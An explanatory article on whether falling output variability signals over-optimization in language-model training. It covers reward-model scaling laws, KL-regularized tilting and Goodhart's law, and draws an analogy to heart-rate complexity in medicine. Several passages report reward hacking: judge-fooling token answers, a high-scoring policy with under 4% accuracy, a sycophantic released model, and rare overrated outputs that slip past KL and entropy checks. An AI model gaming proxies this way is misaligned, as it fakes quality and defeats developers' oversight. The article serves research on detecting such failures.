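# Loss of behavioral variability as an early sign of over-optimized AI

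## What over-optimization is and what an early indicator must do

Over-optimization means continuing to raise a system's score after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall. In artificial intelligence, this usually happens when training language models. Developers cannot measure helpfulness or good judgment directly, so they train the model to raise a score that stands in for these qualities. Checking the real quality is slow and expensive, so a quick, inexpensive early sign of trouble would be valuable. One candidate is a loss of variability, in which the model's behavior differs less and less from one sample, input or occasion to the next. The idea draws on physiology and the theory of tipping points.

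A well-documented case of over-optimization comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers collected human judgments of which of two summaries was better, trained a second model to predict those judgments, and then trained the summarizer to raise the predicted score. To test how far this could go, they trained a range of summarizers, some optimized much more heavily than others, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but under heavier training human preferences diverged from the predictions until the two were anti-correlated.

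One of the over-optimized models used nearly the same form to summarize posts about taking up gymnastics, a broken fridge and a roommate who charges a guest rent. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, three question marks follow, the matter is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the text ends with a plea ("pls halp"). The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. Stiennon and colleagues printed them as examples and did not measure how similar they were, so the examples illustrate the idea but do not test it.

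The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The gold reward is an independent, more trusted measure of the same quality, here the preferences of the human judges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a working test for over-optimization, which is whether the proxy reward rises while the independently measured quality falls from one stage of training to the next.

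Reward hacking is a wider category than over-optimization because it includes any case where a model raises the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws, whether or not quality declines. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition mathematics, using only scores from a second model that grades each step of the reasoning. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4%. This was reward hacking, even though the model had hardly any quality to lose. Overfitting is also different from over-optimization. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, points out that an overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task by the same measure, whereas an over-optimized model can keep improving on new examples, but by the wrong measure.

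### Training against a score

Three kinds of training come up throughout this subject. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate good example answers. It gives the model no score to exploit in the usual sense, and developers mostly use it as a first step.

Preference tuning trains a language model using judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, or "policy", to produce answers with higher scores. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, a penalty for moving away from that model. Direct preference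 optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare the model's answer with a known correct one. Some developers replace the program with a language model as judge, which the model being trained can exploit in new ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run in which the model's answers collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them, and the judge kept rewarding them.

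### Variance, entropy and KL divergence

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. It is the sum of each option's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. KL divergence measures how much a trained model's distribution over answers, p, differs from its starting model's distribution, q. It is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all answers, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

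Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt, of 10, 20, 30 and 40 words, and begins by choosing among them evenly.

| Probabilities of the four answers | Variance of length | Entropy (nats) | KL from the even start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 125 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 104 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 225 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Variability can fall by one measure and rise by another. In the last row, the model has dropped half of its answers and entropy has halved, but the variance of length has nearly doubled because the two remaining answers are the shortest and the longest.

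KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, not how varied either one is. If a model's probabilities for four answers change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, its most likely answer changes but its entropy and the variance of length stay the same. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.17 nats.

### The experiment that fixed the definition

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced the rise and fall of quality in detail. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language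 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the original model follows from n by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats. The other way was reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that gold reward R, counted from zero at the start, followed two simple curves:

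- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines the early gain and β the later downward bend. By calculus, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, and the gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

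The gold score does not always peak at the same KL divergence. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more preference data gave better gold scores, but a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n, so a KL divergence that is alarming under one method may be harmless under the other.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. Since the pothole scored higher than the sponge, the gold model evidently has flaws of its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people want.

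Later work has extended the result. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and its relatives, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of human-style comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward they could reach grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Their theory implies that the safe KL budget grows only with the logarithm. They selected and reweighted sampled answers but trained no policy, so the rule still needs a test in reinforcement learning.

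### Goodhart's law

The general principle is older than language models. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

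- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, and selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into unfamiliar territory, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the proxy.

Noise alone does not explain why gold reward peaks and then falls. If proxy and goal differ by independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the goal, each extra point of proxy reward still brings half a point of gold reward on average, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but does not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind, in which the policy ends up writing answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. A reward model that learned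 "longer is better" from short answers will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce a peak in quality. Wahi's simplest example is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Other proxies make quality decline from the first step, so no early warning is possible.

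### Three claims about variability

Gao and colleagues did not measure how much the answers varied, so their curves cannot show whether variability is related to the peak. People make three different claims about variability and over-optimization, and they often mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another.

The co-occurrence claim is that over-optimized systems have low variability. The Reddit summaries are consistent with this, as is the view in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that sustained optimization favors narrow and repetitive patterns. But if variability drops only when the damage occurs or afterward, the drop gives no early warning.

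Loss of variability is an early indicator only if variability falls before quality does. Testing this requires measuring both repeatedly during the same training run, because comparing a model only before and after training can't show which fell first.

The causal claim is that the loss of variability itself does the harm. In some tasks this is close to true by definition. Developers often measure success with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. A model that repeats one wrong solution k times gains nothing from the extra attempts. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) links the narrowing of solutions during reinforcement learning to a measurable decline in pass@k. The narrowing may still come too late to serve as a warning.

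Loss of variability can be an early sign of over-optimization without causing it, just as a falling barometer can precede a storm without causing it. If it is only a sign, developers who force variability back up would remove the warning without fixing the problem.

There is a good reason to examine variability separately. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that any score given to single outputs can miss a collapse in variability entirely, since each output may be excellent on the measured dimensions. The collapse shows only when someone compares many outputs, and most standard RLHF training loops include no such comparison.

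### Sensitivity, specificity and lead time

An early indicator needs both high sensitivity, the share of over-optimizing runs in which it raises an alarm, and high specificity, the share of sound runs in which it raises none. An alarm that always rings has perfect sensitivity but is useless because it has no specificity. For variability, high specificity seems harder to achieve. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward is enough to narrow a model's outputs, even where several answers are equally valid. If so, variability will also fall in runs where the proxy is perfectly good.

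Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the harm. The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues helps show how much is useful. Without a KL penalty, they found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On their curve, a developer who stops halfway to the peak gets about 85% of the attainable gain, and one who stops four fifths of the way there gets about 98%. Training to one and a half times the peak distance loses 11% of the gain, and training to twice that distance loses 39%. A somewhat early alarm therefore sacrifices little. A slightly late one is also tolerable if the decline is as smooth as on this curve, but not if performance collapses suddenly, as Zhao and colleagues saw.

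Outside the laboratory, a useful indicator often has to respond before the model is released. For example, OpenAI shipped an update of its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it three days later because it validated nearly anything users told it. Lambert recounts that the benchmarks had looked good and users in trials had preferred the new version, though some expert testers had said it "felt off".

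An early indicator would also have to improve on existing checks. Developers can already track KL divergence during training, though the level at which over-optimization sets in depends on the reward model, the data and the method. They can also check the policy with a second, held-out reward model. Lambert describes how researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized against one and scored the policy with both. A growing gap between the two scores is direct evidence that the policy is exploiting the reward model it was optimized against. A variability measure is worth adding only if it detects the problem sooner, takes fewer resources or catches flaws that both reward models share.

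## Why raising a score narrows behavior

Training against a score moves probability from low-scoring outputs to high-scoring ones. As a result, the model often produces a narrower range of outputs, whether or not the score is a good one. The standard training objective, which includes a KL penalty of weight β, has an exact formula for its optimal policy. The formula shows how variability and quality change as optimization gets stronger, and that the two are only loosely connected.

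### The best policy under a KL penalty

Call an output's starting probability p₀, its proxy reward r, and the optimization pressure λ, where λ = 1/β. A weaker KL penalty means more pressure. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(λr) and divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

p = p₀ · exp(λr) / Z

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that it is optimal. Take any policy q and expand the logarithm in its KL divergence from p:

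KL(q from p) = KL(q from p₀) − λ · (mean proxy reward of q) + ln Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging shows that the training objective for q equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from p. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so p is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

Small differences in reward have large effects because of the exponential. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that setting, if one output scores 0.01 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows to about 22,000 times its starting value.

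### When gold reward turns down

If λ rises a little, the logarithm of each output's probability changes at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the current mean. Outputs that score above average gain probability and the others lose it. It follows that the mean of any quantity f changes at the rate Cov(f, r). This is the covariance of f and r under the current policy, meaning the average product of their distances from their means. For the two rewards:

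- mean proxy reward rises at the rate Var(r), the variance of the proxy
- mean gold reward, g, changes at the rate Cov(g, r)

A variance cannot be negative, so more pressure never lowers the mean proxy reward. Gold reward rises as long as outputs with higher proxy scores tend to be better, and falls once the covariance between proxy and gold reward turns negative. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this sign change to locate what they call the hacking threshold. They study a method that draws several answers and picks one at random, with odds that favor high scores. Finding the threshold requires gold scores for a sample of answers, because the covariance cannot be calculated from proxy scores alone.

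The covariance depends on what the policy currently produces, so it can change sign as training reaches unfamiliar outputs. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, in a traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), optimizing the proxy produced cars that stop indefinitely on highway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

The variance of the proxy reward only limits how fast gold reward can change. The covariance between the two rewards can't be larger in size than the product of their standard deviations, so once the model's outputs all have nearly the same proxy reward, further optimization can neither improve nor damage gold reward much. This limit doesn't show how much damage has already happened.

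Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that mean gold reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger, so it could only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is stated for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose four outputs have proxy rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and gold rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, with starting probabilities in the ratio 1 : e⁻⁵ : e⁻²⁰ : e⁻⁴⁵. Mean gold reward is then about 0.99 at λ = 10, 0.01 at λ = 20 and 0.99 again at λ = 30. Under exponential tilting, the conclusion holds if gold reward rises and falls only once as the proxy increases. In general, though, mean gold reward can recover after it falls.

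### An example with four outputs

Suppose a model can give four outputs, A to D, with these values:

| Output | Starting probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |

The proxy scores A, B and C exactly right but gives its highest score to D, which is worthless. The tilting formula gives the following results.

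| λ | Mean proxy | Mean gold | Cov(g, r) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 0.45 | 1.49 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 1.38 |
| 0.65 | 1.72 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.80 | −0.24 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 0.19 | −0.17 | 0.35 |

Gold reward peaks near λ = 0.65. At that point entropy is above its starting value, so the policy is more varied than before training. This happens because the starting model favored the low-scoring outputs, so moving probability toward C and D first evens out the four probabilities and only later concentrates them.

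This follows the general rule that, under tilting, entropy changes at the rate −Cov(ln p₀, r) − λVar(r). The first term is positive when the starting model gives high-scoring outputs low probabilities, as it does here. The second term is zero at the start and never positive, and it usually comes to outweigh the first as the pressure grows. Researchers have applied a token-by-token version of this rule to the loss of entropy in reinforcement learning.

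In this example, an alarm that triggers when entropy drops below its starting value would go off at about λ = 0.91, well after gold reward has peaked. An alarm that triggers when entropy first starts to fall would go off at about λ = 0.45, while gold reward is still rising, which looks like a useful lead time.

Changing only D's gold reward, to 3, makes gold equal proxy everywhere. The policy's probabilities depend only on the starting probabilities, the proxy and λ, which are unchanged, so the entropy column stays the same and both alarms go off at the same points as before. But gold reward now rises throughout, from 1.00 to 2.69 at λ = 2 and on toward 3. A developer who stopped at the early alarm would get a mean gold reward of 1.49, about half of what was available.

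Changing the gold reward can move the peak earlier or later, or remove it, without changing the entropy curve. Entropy alone therefore cannot distinguish good optimization from bad, and neither can any other statistic that uses only the output probabilities, without an independent judgment of the outputs' worth. Entropy could still be informative in practice if flawed proxies tended to narrow a model faster than sound ones, or in a different pattern. The tilting formula gives no reason to expect this, so any such tendency would have to come from the properties of real reward models.

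### How often narrowing comes with harm

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues counted how often gold reward falls as a proxy is optimized in small simulated worlds: grids, branching trees and networks of states with random transitions. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the goal, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from the goal. They then optimized each proxy at increasing pressure. Gold reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

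One study raised pressure in toy worlds with random rewards, either by reducing the weight on an entropy bonus or by lowering the temperature at which the policy chooses its actions. Both methods make the policy less random, so an alarm that rang whenever entropy fell would have been wrong about four times in five. Toy worlds with random rewards are a poor guide to the rate for language models, but the results show that narrowing is much more common than harm.

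Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. They represent each policy as a point in a many-sided solid, based on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Every reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, where it has to turn and continue along the face. If the proxy and the goal point in roughly similar directions, the first stretch improves both. Each later turn may lead to worse performance on the goal, and this is more likely the further apart the two directions are.

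### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Preference tuning can narrow a model even when nobody has made a mistake, because people disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyzes how tuning treats this disagreement. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The usual reward model gives A a reward that is higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(80/20). Tilting multiplies that gap by 1/β before taking the exponential, which raises the odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, so the trained model answers A about 99.9999% of the time.

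The same formula also amplifies much weaker majorities, turning 60% into 98% and 55% into 88%. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 55% majority becomes a near-certainty. Only an exact tie leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it does not avoid the problem. Experiments on preference-tuned models do find less varied outputs.

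Whether this does harm depends on how quality is defined. If gold reward is the share of people who prefer the answer they receive, always giving A satisfies the 80% who prefer it, while giving A and B in proportion to their support satisfies only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The narrow policy is better by that measure, but it fails badly if the aim is to reflect the range of opinion on a contested question, because it never gives B.

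Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, which combines a reward for entropy with a penalty for outputs that are unlikely under the starting model. They propose weighting the two separately. With an entropy weight of 1 and a starting model that gives both options equal probability, the optimum reproduces the 80/20 split. In practice, they got the best results from a compromise, and they note that favoring the majority can help when disagreement is mostly noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset used for the study. The standard DPO model did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. The more varied model did better on hard problems when given many attempts, and beat the standard model by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems when each had 128 attempts.

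### Collapse among equally good answers

Many tasks have several correct answers, and a verifier gives them all the same reward. As Dymetman points out, a policy that always repeats one correct answer has the same expected reward as one that uses every correct answer. Expected reward alone therefore provides no reason to keep more than one.

The training process itself can also narrow behavior. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes a model that picks one outcome at a time and improves by following the gradient of expected reward. The upward push on each outcome is its advantage (its reward minus the current average) multiplied by its probability. The more frequent of two equally good outcomes therefore gets the bigger push, which widens its lead.

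For example, let two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, with a wrong answer taking the other 50%. Solving the equations in that paper gives these results:

| Share of correct answers | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 |

The paper describes the ratio as growing exponentially. This overstates the growth for equally good answers, because the advantages shrink as the wrong answer disappears. The ratio keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Output diversity falls even though accuracy improves the whole time.

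In theory, a KL penalty changes the outcome. Under the tilting formula, outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio at any λ, so the two correct answers would stay at 3 to 2. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that, for the same reason, if the starting model strongly favors one correct answer, no setting of the penalty will correct the imbalance.

In practice, the protection is weaker than this suggests. With few samples, a rare correct answer may never come up and so never be rewarded, which *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* calls selection bias. An answer with a probability of 1% has about an even chance of being missed in 64 samples. Developers also often use a very small β or drop the penalty. *Whatever Remains Must Be True (2025)* shows that as β shrinks, the expected reward dominates the gradient, even when the ideal policy for that β is diverse.

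The network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman tested this with a toy model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model chooses each token based only on the one before, so it can't use the first token to choose the last. It can be reliably correct only by repeating itself. At λ = 5, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and from λ = 10 upward it put nearly all of it on 000. Entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04. The ideal policy, which keeps all nine correct sequences in their starting proportions, has an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

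Part of the fall, from 3.1 to 2.0, comes from losing wrong answers, which is the purpose of training. The rest comes from losing correct answers. A single entropy measurement combines the two losses, and both occurred here with a perfect verifier. Trying to keep entropy high does not always help. *Differential Smoothing* found that an entropy bonus helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on a set of competition mathematics problems with few solutions. An entropy penalty had the opposite effects.

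### Rare, extreme errors in the proxy

Stronger optimization may not noticeably change the policy's probabilities if the proxy is sometimes wildly wrong. Everything so far has assumed that it does. The proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an error. This error has a heavy tail if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with the sizes of earthquakes or fortunes. A normally distributed error has a light tail.

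*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when the proxy reward's error is heavy-tailed and gold reward is light-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in gold reward. It only has to produce a few extremely overrated outputs slightly more often. Suppose one output starts with a probability of one in a million and has a proxy reward 10,000 points above the usual level. If the policy shifts to producing it once in a thousand times, the mean proxy reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, and entropy rises by about 0.005 nats if it started at 3. Neither a measure of variability nor a limit on KL divergence would catch this kind of reward hacking.

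Light-tailed errors are much less of a problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is also independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit, then mean gold reward grows without bound as the KL penalty goes to zero and the policy moves far from where it started.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a simpler form of optimization, which keeps only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. They asked how proxy and goal relate among the survivors:

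- With normal errors and a normally distributed goal, the correlation fades toward zero, but extremely slowly.
- With exponential errors and a goal that cannot exceed 1, it reaches zero, and stricter selection neither helps nor hurts.
- With errors that follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, and the same bounded goal, it turns negative. The average goal rises with stricter selection and then falls sharply.

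When errors are heavy-tailed, a suggested rough limit on how selective one can safely be depends on the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top 49% of candidates may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 lowers the limit to 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence, and it would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about undetectable hacks of this kind, at least for these two models.

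It is less reassuring about harm in general, because the favorable theorem requires the error to be independent of gold reward, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not. The four-output example has no tail, since no reward exceeds 3, but gold reward still collapses because the proxy's only error falls on the output with the highest score. When the set of outputs is finite and a single output has the top score, strong optimization converges on that output, so the result depends on how good it is.

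## Loss of complexity in aging and diseased bodies

Although the mathematics of optimization doesn't imply that narrower behavior is worse, physiologists have a theory that connects the two and more than thirty years of measurements to test it with. In a healthy heart at rest, the interval between beats keeps changing over seconds, minutes and hours. In many old or sick people, it changes less or follows a simpler pattern.

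In 1992, Lewis Lipsitz and Ary Goldberger proposed a general explanation, now called the loss-of-complexity hypothesis, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Several feedback loops adjust the heartbeat at once. For example, breathing speeds it up and slows it down every few seconds, and a reflex slows it when blood pressure rises. The loops work at different speeds and influence one another, which produces an irregular but structured signal. The hypothesis is that aging and disease disable some of the loops or weaken the connections between them. The signal then becomes simpler, and the body becomes less able to adapt, as Sturmberg, Bennett and colleagues explain in *The trajectory of life* (2015).

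If this is right, a loss of complexity in a recording made at rest could show that the body has become less adaptable before it meets a stress it can't handle.

### Why white noise is variable but not complex

Complexity here means structured irregularity across several time scales, not the size of the fluctuations. *Variability vs. Complexity*, a tutorial from PhysioNet, an online library of physiological recordings, shows two recordings of heart rate during sleep, each about 15 minutes long, with nearly the same mean and variance. One is from a healthy person. The other is from a patient with sleep apnea, whose airway repeatedly closes, and it rises and falls in a regular cycle that healthy sleepers never show. Variance doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't depend on the order of the values.

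Sample entropy takes order into account. It measures how often stretches of a recording that start out alike stay alike:

1. Take every run of m successive beat intervals, where m is usually 2.
2. Count the pairs of runs that match, meaning that their corresponding values differ by no more than a tolerance r, often 20% of the recording's standard deviation. Call this count B.
3. Extend each run by one interval and count the pairs that still match. Call this count A.
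4. Sample entropy is −ln(A/B).

In a perfectly repeating rhythm, every match continues, so sample entropy is zero. White noise is a series of independent random values, so past values don't help predict the next one. If the values are normally distributed and the tolerance is 20% of their standard deviation, about 11% of matches continue, and sample entropy is 2.19.

The sample entropy of real heartbeats falls between that of a perfectly regular rhythm and that of white noise. *Aging and cardiovascular complexity* (Balasubramanian and Nagaraj, 2016) analyzed recordings of 20 healthy people aged 21 to 34 and 20 aged 68 to 81, who lay watching Disney's *Fantasia* to stay awake. On stretches of 80 beats, average sample entropy was 1.51 in the young and 1.15 in the old, as the loss-of-complexity hypothesis predicts. But a heart that beat at random would score higher than either group, so higher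 sample entropy does not always mean better health.

PhysioNet uses Mozart's *Jupiter* symphony to illustrate the problem. Shuffling its notes destroys the melody, harmony and larger form, but the notes vary just as much as before, and the sequence has higher entropy because it is less predictable.

Costa, Goldberger and Peng developed multiscale entropy to deal with this. The method divides the recording into consecutive windows of τ beats, replaces each window with its average, and computes the sample entropy of the resulting shorter series. It then repeats the calculation for larger windows. The complexity index is the sum of the entropies over a chosen range of window sizes.

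Averaging cancels out white noise, because its ups and downs are independent. The following values come from the formula for normally distributed noise, with the tolerance fixed at 20% of the original standard deviation:

| Beats per window (τ) | Standard deviation (original = 1) | Matches that survive | Sample entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 11% | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 22% | 1.50 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.65 |
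| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 0.17 |

A signal with structure at many time scales loses less entropy when averaged over longer windows. In a 1/f signal, the slow swings are strong enough that averaging removes little of the fluctuation, so entropy stays high. *Generalized Multiscale Entropy Analysis* (Costa and Goldberger, 2015) notes that the complexity index is low for both periodic signals and white noise and close to its maximum for 1/f signals.

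Part of this result comes from how the method sets the tolerance. Averaged white noise is still white noise and is no easier to predict. Its entropy falls in the table only because the fluctuations shrink while the tolerance stays the same. If the tolerance shrank with them, the entropy would be 2.19 in every row. Multiscale entropy therefore reflects both how irregular a signal is at each time scale and how much it still fluctuates there. The result also depends on the window sizes, since white noise could still score highest if the index covered only very short ones.

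### Heart failure and atrial fibrillation

Costa and Goldberger compared 24-hour recordings from 26 healthy younger people (average age 35), 46 healthy older people (average age 65) and 43 patients with moderate to severe heart failure. Their version of the method takes the variance of each window instead of its average, so that it tracks bursts of activity. The complexity index, which is the sum of the entropies for windows of 10 to 100 beats, averaged 75 in the younger group, 39 in the older group and 21 in the patients. The patients were almost ten years younger on average than the healthy older group, so age can't explain their lower scores.

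However, the two groups' scores overlap. The standard deviation was about 16 in the healthy older group and 14 among the patients. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient has a lower score than a randomly chosen healthy older person about 80% of the time. The difference between the groups is good support for a theory of disease, but an alarm based on these scores would make many mistakes.

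Atrial fibrillation shows why the longer time scales matter. In this disorder, the heart's main pumping chambers respond to disorganized signals at nearly random intervals. The rhythm is close to white noise over short periods, so its entropy is high, and a monitor set to detect low variability would miss it. Stein and colleagues have similarly objected that other erratic rhythms can raise variability without being healthy. Using multiscale entropy, Costa and colleagues found lower complexity in atrial fibrillation, heart failure and aging. But *A mathematics for medicine* points out that the loss in atrial fibrillation became visible only after a certain amount of averaging.

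The amount of variability is also related to health. In 1987, Kleiger and colleagues linked low heart rate variability to death after a heart attack. West and Turalska cite that result and similar ones for coronary artery disease and heart failure in *Hypothetical Control of Heart Rate Variability* (2019). In the recordings they analyzed, the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats averaged 122 milliseconds in healthy people, 109 in patients with milder heart failure and 86 in those with severe heart failure.

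The difference is much clearer in severe disease. By the same rough calculation, a severely ill patient has a lower standard deviation than a healthy person about 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for a patient with milder disease and 50% by chance. Standard deviation therefore works poorly in mild disease, where an early indicator is most useful.

West and Turalska also measured how often beat-to-beat changes were extreme compared with a person's usual changes. This index rose from 0.33 in healthy people to 0.56 in milder heart failure and 0.63 in severe heart failure, and it distinguished the milder patients from healthy people about 95% of the time. The patients' hearts varied slightly less overall, but a larger share of the variation came in sudden jumps, which a measure of overall variability alone would not show.

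### Injured patients

Emergency medicine is a harder test because doctors have to act quickly on short recordings. *A mathematics for medicine* describes a study by Cancio and colleagues of 70 acutely injured combat casualties in an emergency department in Iraq. Multiscale entropy was lower in the high-risk casualties than in the low-risk ones.

*Clinical Applications of Heart Rate Variability in the Triage and Assessment* describes an earlier study of trauma patients before they reached the hospital. The researchers screened 117 patients but could use the recordings of only 31, because the analysis needed 800 consecutive beats with no stray ones. Among those 31, a measure closely related to sample entropy was better than heart rate or blood pressure at distinguishing survivors from patients who died. A later analysis found that sample entropy still predicted death with only 200 beats. This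 makes the method more practical, but the analysis used the same patients, so it does not independently confirm the original result.

Complexity in these studies reflects how badly hurt someone is. Measuring it may help doctors decide whom to treat first, but it gives no early warning because the injury has already happened.

### Whether the loss comes first

Studies that follow people over time come closer to testing whether a loss of complexity gives early warning. *Reduced Complexity of Pulse Rate Is Associated With Faster Cognitive Decline* (2025) recorded the pulse of 503 older adults, with an average age of 82, overnight and tested their thinking and memory at the same visit and at least once later. According to Mass General Brigham's *pulse rate measure predicts cognitive decline*, the participants belonged to the Rush Memory and Aging Project and wore a fingertip sensor. The researchers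 measured complexity with distribution entropy, which considers all the distances between runs instead of counting matches within a tolerance.

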